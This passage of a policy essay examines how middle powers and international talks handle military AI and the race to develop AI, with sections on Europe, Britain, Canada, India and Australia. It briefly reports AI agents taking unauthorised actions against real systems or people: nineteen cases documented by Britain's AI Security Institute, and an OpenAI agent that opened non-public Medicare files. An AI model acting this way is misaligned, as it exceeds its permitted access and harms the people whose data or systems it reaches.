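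The 2025 resolution on military AI led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary promise to keep it out of decisions to kill. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that they agreed on little except to keep talking, and that Russia opposed any binding measure.

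Separate talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have gone slightly further. In September 2026, with the Netherlands as chair, 128 states agreed on a text defining these weapons. Middle powers are on both sides of the push for negotiations. In the Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a group that funds work in this area, named Brazil, Ireland and Norway as leaders of the push and India as one of its main opponents, along with the United States, Russia and Israel.

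The same 128 states agreed on 21 November to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, but the talks run by consensus, so any state can block a proposal. The agreement leaves open whether any rules would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and that the final text uses "develop" instead.

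The countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere without the large military powers, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would then have to decide whether to give up weapons that their rivals could keep.

### Whether signing costs anything

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister at the time of the A Coruña summit, called this problem a "prisoner's dilemma". He told Reuters that governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves when their adversaries do not. The Asia Research Institute essay describes American and Chinese military AI in the same way.

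A prisoner's dilemma arises only when restraint puts a country at a disadvantage, and the declaration takes almost no capability away from its signatories. An army that follows it must spend time and money on tests and records, but can still build any weapon that it could lawfully build before. The most demanding principle is that AI should support human judgement, though the signatories accept that the right degree of human involvement depends on the situation. A ship could therefore still let its defences fire automatically at incoming missiles.

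Ukraine's signature is good evidence that signing the declaration restricts a country very little. Ukraine is fighting for its survival against Russia, a larger country that did not sign. Both armies use drones that can keep steering towards a target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. The declaration does not require Ukraine to remove that function, and the Ukrainian government would have been very unlikely to sign a text that did.

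Finland shows how a government behaves when restraint means giving up a useful weapon. It had joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Russia never did. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland decided that it might need the mines, and its withdrawal from the treaty took effect on 10 January 2026. The summit took place less than a month later, and Finland endorsed its declaration, which did not require it to give up any weapon.

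Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty too, and none of them is on Spain's list of endorsers. Finland, Norway and Ukraine also border Russia but signed, so fear of Russia probably doesn't explain the absences by itself. Some governments may worry that a voluntary text will become binding, or that opponents at home will use it against a weapon the government needs. These political risks are real, but much less serious than giving up a weapon.

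Brekelmans's description therefore fits a binding ban on autonomous weapons much better than it fits the document he was discussing. Signing the declaration requires little, which also makes it a weak answer to a real prisoner's dilemma. If signing changes nothing about an army's weapons, a rival learns little from the signature and has no reason to build fewer of its own.

Brekelmans also said that the speed of Russian and Chinese development made it more urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, and that "the two go hand-in-hand". If that is right, countries can adopt many safeguards and still keep pace.

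### When safeguards help an army fight

The case for this view is that commanders need weapons that work, and an army that has not tested its software will find the faults in battle. A system that an enemy can fool with false data is a military weakness as well as a legal problem. Operators who know when a system tends to fail can rely on it the rest of the time, but those who do not may trust it too much or switch it off.

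Poor safeguards in military systems could be deadly even before the current generation of AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. British investigators blamed several factors, including the system's rules for classifying targets and its crew's training. Better testing and training would have protected coalition pilots without helping Iraq.

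How much testing is worth doing depends on how fast the enemy adapts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brigade launches 100 drones a week and the enemy changes its jamming every six weeks. After each change, drones running the old software hit their targets only 10 percent of the time. If the brigade releases new software immediately, faults limit the hit rate to 35 percent, which gives 210 hits in six weeks. If it tests the software for two weeks first, the hit rate rises to 60 percent after release. The brigade then gets 20 hits during testing and 240 afterwards, for a total of 260. But if testing takes four weeks, the total is only 160. In this example, testing produces more hits than immediate release only if it takes less than three weeks.

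An army in a fast-moving war has good reason to speed up its tests, and may sometimes have reason to skip one. Human approval can stop a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle, but an operator cannot approve an attack once the enemy has jammed the signal.

Other safeguards mainly protect people outside the army that uses them. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, said at A Coruña that well-governed military AI could reduce harm to civilians by improving situational awareness and showing commanders what is uncertain (UNIDIR, 2026). That may be true, and more accurate attacks also waste less ammunition. But competition gives armies a much stronger reason to make weapons reliable than to make them humane. An army that cares only about winning will drop a check that slows down an attack and saves only enemy civilians.

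### India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days and used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area and then dive at a target.

India and Pakistan have been working on military AI for years. India created a Defence AI Council and an agency to run its projects in 2019, and in 2022 it presented 75 military products that used AI. Pakistan's air force opened an AI centre in 2020. In October 2024 India's defence ministry launched a framework for judging whether military AI is reliable, safe and secure. India has not endorsed the A Coruña declaration, but its framework suggests that it accepts much of the content and objects to making the commitment internationally.

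Pakistan endorsed the declaration and has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. It may be sincere, but it would also gain from a ban, because India spends about eight times as much on its armed forces and could probably buy or build many more such weapons without one.

For these two countries, slowing down might mean agreeing not to use drones that choose their own targets, or not to let AI take part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Either promise would be hard to check. Radar can detect a drone, and its wreckage may show what computer and sensors it carried. But whether the drone needs a person's approval to attack depends on its software, which an engineer can change overnight. Neither country would let the other inspect its nuclear command systems.

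India and Pakistan could more easily agree to warn each other of large drone exercises than to limit what they build. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992 and have given notice of ballistic missile tests since 2005. Similar notice of drone exercises would make it less likely that one side mistook an exercise for an attack.

India and Pakistan have a strong common interest in avoiding accidental escalation. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan did not fire back, and India later dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedures. An automated system set to respond at once might have left no time to find out that the launch was an accident.

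A bigger obstacle is that India does not see Pakistan as its only rival. On 2 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Pakistani and Belarusian resolution on regional control of conventional arms by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel against. India's delegate called the idea of a regional balance "unrealistic" because countries' security concerns extend beyond their own region, according to ETV Bharat's *India, Israel Vote Against UNGA Draft On Regional Conventional Arms Control* (2026).

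The objection applies equally to AI, although the resolution was not about it. India's main concern outside the region is almost certainly China, which in turn compares itself with the United States. If neither India nor China is willing to fall behind its larger rival, an agreement between India and Pakistan can limit very little unless China and the United States slow down too.

### North and South Korea

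South Korea has done as much as any country to promote rules for military AI, while building up its own military AI. The defence plan it adopted in 2023 relies on AI and on machines that fight alongside soldiers. The country is short of young men, and its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in July 2025, compared with more than a million troops in North Korea.

South Korea is short of soldiers, so it would want more machines even if North Korea stopped developing them. If it slowed down, it would have to find more soldiers or guard the border with fewer people. A promise by the North to hold back might remove some of the South's other reasons for developing military AI, but it would not relieve the shortage.

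North Korea appears determined to compete. In March 2025 its leader, Kim Jong Un, watched tests of attack drones that state media said used AI, and called for unmanned systems and AI to have top priority. Outsiders cannot tell from such reports how capable the drones are. North Korea opposed all three UN resolutions in the table and has not endorsed the A Coruña declaration.

North Korea could observe the South's restraint much more easily than the South could observe the North's. South Korea's parliament debates the defence budget, its newspapers report on weapons programmes, and its companies advertise their products at trade fairs. If the South cancelled a large programme, the North would probably notice. The North publishes only what it wants others to see, so it could stop announcing tests and continue in secret, especially since a software project needs no missile silo or reactor that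 a satellite could photograph.

The two countries have had more success limiting things they can see. In a 2018 agreement, they banned drones from flying within 10 kilometres of the border in the west and 15 kilometres in the east. Each side also withdrew from 11 guard posts and sent soldiers across the border to inspect the posts the other had left. A similar agreement could keep armed drones away from the border regardless of their software, and radar could detect many violations.

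The 2018 agreement still failed. In December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed into the South, and one came close to the presidential office in Seoul. The South suspended the agreement's no-fly zone in November 2023 after the North launched a spy satellite. The North then abandoned the agreement and put soldiers and weapons back at its guard posts.

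## How governments have framed the choice

South Korea builds military AI and also sponsors UN resolutions on how armies should use it. Most middle powers mix policies in this way, so few of their leaders describe their policy as either racing or slowing down. They talk about a race their country must not lose, about sovereignty, safety or development, or about a place between the two blocs.

A government's fears about AI depend partly on what it expects AI to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. In the "dominance" doctrine, the first owner of artificial superintelligence gains overwhelming power. In the "extinction" doctrine, humanity loses control of it. In the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much human work without making one state supreme or ending civilisation. Most middle-power strategies fit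 the replacement doctrine, since they promise growth and express concern about jobs. In autumn 2026, British and Canadian ministers also began to talk about loss of control, but they kept their plans for growth.

### South Korea and the cost of a lost day

South Korean President Lee Jae-myung told parliament in his November 2025 budget speech that a country one day late fell a month behind in the industrial age and a year behind in the information age, but would fall a generation behind in the age of AI. His government wants South Korea to rank third in the world in AI, after the United States and China, and that budget roughly tripled AI spending to 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion).

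Lee's comparison doesn't fit the recent record, in which Chinese developers have stayed less than a year behind the leaders despite a late start. The comparison also makes any delay look reckless, even one to test a system properly.

South Korea nevertheless has one of the few binding AI laws outside Europe. Its AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to manage the risks of their systems and tell users when they are dealing with AI. Startups complained that its terms were vague, while civic groups said it did too little for people harmed by AI. The government promised not to fine anyone for at least a year. Officials acknowledged that no model yet met the threshold for the law's strictest safety duties, so the law has hardly slowed companies down.

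### The EU and France

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that global leadership in AI was still up for grabs. In September 2026 she told the European Parliament that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) calls this a major shift from the previous year, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's independence.

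Independence was still the overall theme of von der Leyen's *State of the Union 2026 Address*, in which she said that "the fate of Europe must remain in the hands of Europeans" (von der Leyen, 2026). But she now expected most of the benefit of AI to come from its use in factories, hospitals, farms and power grids. She compared AI to the printing press, which a German invented and all of Western Europe learned to use.

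Von der Leyen also gave the September calls to pace AI development their clearest official support. She said that the heads of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and that governments had no reason to be vaguer than the companies. The steps she announced in response were partnerships and a meeting, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), which lists the initiatives in her speech, says the meeting is meant to support the industry's own efforts. In the same speech, she promised more computing power for Europe, without saying how much.

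Von der Leyen can want American companies to slow down and Europeans to put AI to use without contradicting herself, but she did not say what would happen if the companies sped up again. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that Brussels still had no credible plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails after the Commission had worked with the industry to loosen the EU's digital rules.

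Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface warned that a continent that builds nothing close to the frontier may lose the ability to judge what others build, because skill in building AI and skill in checking it tend to grow together. Britain is partial evidence against this, because its government tests frontier models even though no British-owned company makes them. But the government recruits in London, where Google DeepMind has trained AI researchers for years, and most European capitals have nothing similar.

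The French government rejected the calls. On the day of von der Leyen's speech, the finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the calls came from "those at the top of the class", who wanted everyone behind them to slow down so that they could stay first. He wanted France and Europe to speed up their use of AI in order to control its risks, according to Reuters' *Calls to slow AI benefit US sector leaders, says French finance minister*. In June, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, had likewise accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

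Lescure's objection is much stronger against some proposals than others. A costly safety rule that applied to every developer would hurt Mistral more than OpenAI, which has far more money to spend on complying. But Amodei mainly asked the leading companies to slow down, and if they did so alone, Mistral would have a better chance of catching up. Mensch also has an interest, since he sells a competing product, but none of these motives is evidence of whether the warnings are true.

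In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of planned AI investment in France, most of it private and much of it from foreign investors such as the United Arab Emirates. On 3 December 2026, he called for more public and private money so that Europe could keep up with the United States and China. He also warned companies against replacing junior staff with language models, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

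### Two plans for Europe

Two texts from 2026 take opposite sides on what Europe should do. *Europe 2031*, a work of fiction by a group of AI experts, appeared on 11 June, the day before the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. It follows a European civil servant who cannot persuade her superiors to invest faster, and it ends with the EU close to breaking up. Jo Caudron, a Belgian writer and technology adviser, wrote a response later that year. This table uses his account of the scenario.

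| | *Europe 2031* | Caudron's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **What goes wrong** | Europe invests too little, too late, and is irrelevant by 2031 | Europe chases a lead it cannot win and grows more dependent on the United States |
| **What to do** | Become the best place to build data centres, with special zones and lighter rules | Leave the frontier race and concentrate on using AI well |
| **Where the models come from** | American companies, which guarantee access | Open-weight and other cheaper models for most work |

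In *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, Caudron argues that most companies and governments could do their work well with last year's AI models. He compares the best models to a Ferrari, and says that somebody who has to improve public transport in Paris has no use for one and would do better with cargo bikes and self-driving minibuses.

He allows that a police chase might need a Ferrari, but says such cases are very rare. Cyber defence makes them more common than he suggests. In late November 2026, the British and Canadian governments were both dealing with attacks on their systems that they thought were AI-assisted.

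Caudron's better argument is that the harder Europe tried to close the gap, the more it would rely on the United States, because its new data centres would use American chips and run American models. He thinks guarantees of access are worthless because American systems stay under American law, and he cites the Cloud Act and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. But these laws mainly give American authorities access to data. The export controls Washington used in June are the better reason to doubt a guarantee.

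Computing power and models also carry different risks, because the US government could switch off a model running in California much more easily than it could take away chips already installed in a European company's building. Europe could therefore follow part of the scenario's advice by building data centres, and then run open-weight models on them, as Caudron prefers. It would still need American chips for any further data centres.

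Caudron is least convincing on military and economic threats. He argues that no superpower could risk using AI as a weapon, because doing so would make the world order collapse. That may be true of an all-out attack, but the June cut-off put pressure on America's allies without causing such a collapse, and a superpower could do a lot of harm with measures of that size.

In her speech, von der Leyen draws on both sides. Like Caudron, she doesn't think Europe must lead at the frontier, but she also wants more data centres, as the scenario recommends.

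### Britain's move from winning to warning

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, launched Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 with a promise to "win the global race". He was still enthusiastic in June 2026, though he urged technology companies to do more to keep people safe (Moore, 2026, *Keir Starmer says the UK is “on the precipice of something truly extraordinary”*).

His successor, Andy Burnham, took office that summer and soon faced demands for action. On 11 September, the day before Amodei published his essay, the government rejected a proposal for a "kill switch". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, wanted ministers to have the legal power to order a malfunctioning model shut down in an emergency. A spokesperson replied that blocking models in Britain "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere", according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for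 ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

This is the usual argument against restraint by a small country, but it only partly answers Clement-Jones. The power he proposed was meant to stop an emergency. It might do that if the model were running in a British data centre, whatever happened abroad, but it would do little against a model on a server in Texas.

The first ministerial reply to Amodei was friendly and vague. Angela Rayner, the housing secretary, said she was pleased that companies were talking about AI's threats as well as its opportunities, and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute. Tom Tugendhat, the Conservative shadow foreign secretary, doubted that government could keep up. He said "We can't pass laws against mathematics", as LBC reported in *Angela Rayner ‘pleased’ AI companies talking about threats*.

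Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went much further at his party's conference, claiming that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the electricity and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer, said Narayan was overstating the law. Breese (2026) explains in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that copyright owners may sue a developer who copies their work without a licence, but that this is different from a ban. A company can also train its model abroad. Getty Images dropped part of its case against Stability AI after accepting that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

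The shortage of data centres is not a reliable safety policy either. Starmer planned to increase computing power for public research at least twentyfold by 2030, so Britain was trying to remove one of the obstacles Narayan had cited. In October Narayan was more careful, saying that Britain would "legislate wherever necessary" but could not isolate itself from models that others distributed openly (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

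On 30 November Burnham gave the strongest warning by any of these leaders. He told a committee of MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that nations must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails that he wants the G20, the group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to accept in a "Manchester Compact":

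- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Three of these would let a company go as fast as it liked. The first might force it to slow down, if someone had the authority to decide that the company was not in control. Burnham hopes the compact will be signed in November 2027, which is a long wait if he is right that the tipping point is close.

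Britain's best claim to influence is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023. It has more than a hundred technical experts, and companies let it test their models before release. Its American counterpart has about an eighth of its budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In July 2026 the institute published an account of nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Other governments need this kind of evidence, but most cannot collect it themselves. Burnham has offered them the institute's help, and the institute is drafting standards for the G20 to discuss.

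That influence depends on the companies' goodwill, since no British law obliges them to hand over a model. It is also limited in Washington, as the June cut-off showed. The 2026 budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. That is a large sum for a middle power to spend on safety, and some of it will pay for protection against attacks that Britain cannot prevent.

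### Canada between the blocs

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, gave middle powers their best-known slogan at Davos in January 2026, when he said they had to act together because a country that was not at the table was on the menu. He argued that a middle power negotiating alone with a dominant state did so from weakness. He mentioned AI briefly, saying that Canada was working with other democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the giant companies that own most data centres.

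The speech was mainly about dependence, and so is Canada's AI alliance with Germany. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in September that the alliance was "very much" about not relying on the United States and China, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026).

Carney responded to the September calls by proposing a "technology stability board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board monitors risks to the world's financial system and recommends rules, which its members can choose to put into their own law. Both the United States and China are members. A similar board for AI could give middle powers a seat alongside the two leaders, but it could not order a company to stop training a model.

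After talks with other G7 ministers, Evan Solomon, the AI minister, described a more ambitious board that would examine models before release to check that they did what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board, on which the proposal is based, doesn't inspect banks, so Solomon's version would need powers and staff that the Financial Stability Board lacks.

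Ten weeks later Solomon called the need for a global safety board urgent but did not say whether anyone had agreed to create it. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) reports that he spoke days after an attack on federal systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

When Solomon was asked in September whether he thought AI was an existential risk, he said only that the government took all the risks seriously. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading on safety, he pointed to planned rules on chatbots and to C$150 million for the researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. Canada and Germany together will give up to C$300 million to Bengio's organisation, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

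Canada is spending more on AI growth than on safety. Its national AI strategy gave C$50 million to the country's AI Safety Institute, and in December Solomon added C$2 million for research on cyberattacks. A new fund will invest C$500 million in small technology companies, and a C$1.7 billion programme is attracting researchers from abroad. The government also pays half of some companies' computing costs, or 80 percent if they use a Canadian supplier, according to Imprint's *Federal Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation talks jobs and AI* (2026). Bengio's project is the only large item that counts as spending on both growth and safety.

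Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, was the most prominent Canadian critic of the calls for pacing. Amodei had asked Washington to relax competition law so that AI companies could work together on safety, which Gomez called a red flag. He said a few companies in Silicon Valley should not set the standards and then "pull up the ladder behind them". He also objected to people who put the chance of human extinction at 10 percent, because the number is a guess that sounds like a measurement. He is right about the number, but a government deciding how much to spend on a danger that nobody can measure still has to make some guess of its own.

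### Development first in India and Australia

India's government treats AI mainly as a means of national development. Its AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 include a principle called "Innovation over Restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution, all else being equal. The guidelines recommend relying on existing laws for now. The government had already committed 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) to its IndiaAI Mission, which rents out computing power cheaply and supports companies that train models in Indian languages.

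In February 2026 India hosted the fourth global AI summit. Britain had named the first, in 2023, a "safety" summit, France had named the third an "action" summit, and India chose "impact". Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted AI to serve the poorer countries of the global South as well as rich ones. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration about sharing AI's benefits. The two superpowers have both endorsed few other texts on AI, and they probably accepted this one because it required so little of them. India also joined Pax Silica during the summit.

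Indians disagree about how hard their country should try to keep up with the leaders in AI. In January 2026, economists at India's finance ministry recommended small, specialised models. The investor Anirudh Suri is more ambitious, suggesting in *Digital swing states*, published in Hindustan Times, that India, France and Japan pool their talent, clean electricity and precision engineering, and share a reserve of computing power. If the United States restricted access to its models or chips, the three could threaten to switch to open-weight models or to chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor design.

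Switching models would be fairly easy, but switching chips would be much harder because the three would probably still need TSMC to make the new designs. Suri also concedes that members of such a group would be tempted to make separate deals, as many countries did over American tariffs.

Australia's National AI Plan, published in December 2025, aims to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep people safe. It dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI, which the government's economic advisers had warned against, and set aside A$29.9 million for an AI safety institute. Ed Husic, who had proposed the guardrails as a minister, kept arguing for a dedicated AI law.

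The plan said little about AI agents that attack a government on their own. An Australian inquiry is now examining how an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files. Investigators can examine the Australian systems, but much of the evidence about why the agent acted as it did is probably in OpenAI's records in California. The inquiry may therefore depend on the company's cooperation, and could test whether a middle power can hold a foreign developer to account after its agent has caused harm.

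It is less clear how the governments of India, Australia and South Korea responded to the September calls. Their earlier policies lean towards growth, but all three predate the incidents that changed the tone of the British and Canadian governments.

### What the law requires

A speech costs little, so enacted rules are a better guide to how seriously a government takes a danger. The twenty-jurisdiction survey by Schwab and colleagues shows the rules as they stood on 30 July 2026, before the autumn's warnings. One part of it covers duties to assess the risks that AI systems pose:

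| | In the government's words | Binding duty to assess risks |
|---|---|---|
| **EU, including France** | "Pace the frontier" | Yes, on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| **South Korea** | A day late is a generation behind | Yes, on AI companies, but the law names no catastrophic risk |
| **Australia** | Capture the opportunity | One standard, for suppliers of certain internet services |
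| **Britain** | Humans must always retain control | None |
| **Canada** | "Set something up very quickly" | None |
| **India** | "Innovation over Restraint" | None |

Britain and Canada talked most about danger in the autumn, but neither had a binding duty of this kind. South Korea had one, although its president talked most about speed. British documents list more kinds of AI risk than those of any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but they contain only recommendations, and the state usually does the monitoring itself.

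Rules on testing follow the same pattern. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, six of them in binding law. Ninety let the party concerned check itself, and only thirty allow for an independent tester. Most of the 136 name a kind of test but set no standard for passing it.

Burnham's principle is especially poorly covered in the survey. Only four provisions mention testing whether people can stop or override a system, three in a framework from the Australian state of New South Wales and one in India's guidelines. The AI Security Institute may well test for this in practice, but no published British rule in the survey required it.

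Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves about South Korea. Their summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU makes developers have their models evaluated, but their detailed findings list Article 30 of the Korean law as a binding provision that applies to developers. The confusion may arise because the article requires companies only to try to have certain high-risk systems certified.

Counting provisions has limits, because one article of the EU's AI Act can matter more than ten British recommendations. The EU's rules are also less firm than they look, because its most detailed instructions on safety are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that sign it. The EU has since removed the Commission's power to extend such a code to all other companies. In Canada, an expert told Schwab and colleagues that a government code for AI companies has little effect because the main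 frontier developers have not signed it. The expert expected no general AI law, since the government's priority was to help companies sell their products.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at the University of Cambridge, warned that describing AI as a race could start one or make an existing one worse. A government that hears its rival talk of winning will expect that rival to cut corners, and may decide to do the same. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

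He allows that there might be something to win. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he sets out the conditions for the winner's advantage to last. For example, AI would have to speed up AI research, and the leader would have to be able to keep or extend its lead beyond some point. He considers it plausible that AI will eventually reach such a point.

The American "missile gap" shows how a false belief about who is winning can help justify an arms build-up. In the late 1950s politicians and newspapers claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The American build-up continued anyway, to about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union then built up its own force. Other causes also drove both programmes.

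Whether talk matters this much in AI depends on which game the leaders are playing. In the trust game described earlier, restraint is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to hold back too. If hostile speeches lowered a state's estimate of that chance from 60 to 40 percent, it would do better to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state races at either estimate, so less hostile language would not help.

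Those who reject the criticism reply that the competition is real and would continue under any other name. American and Chinese companies compete for customers and researchers, and Washington restricts chip exports to keep China behind. Von der Leyen no longer says Europe must lead at the frontier, but she still wants more computing power. Rival laboratories released new models in the same autumn that Burnham stopped promising to win the race.

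Both sides have a point, because some of the competition comes from interests that exist regardless of what leaders say, and some comes from fear of what a rival will do. A middle power's language affects its own policy more than it affects leading developers such as OpenAI. Lee gave his warning about a lost day while asking parliament to triple the AI budget. A government that talks about a race to build models also tends to judge itself by its distance from the leader, and South Korea set its developers a target based on that distance.

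Even critics of the race framing still use its language. Caudron wants Europe to swap its sprint for a "marathon" in putting AI to use, and RUSI urges Britain and Canada to win the "deployment race". But "race" describes deployment poorly, because many countries can do well at it at the same time.
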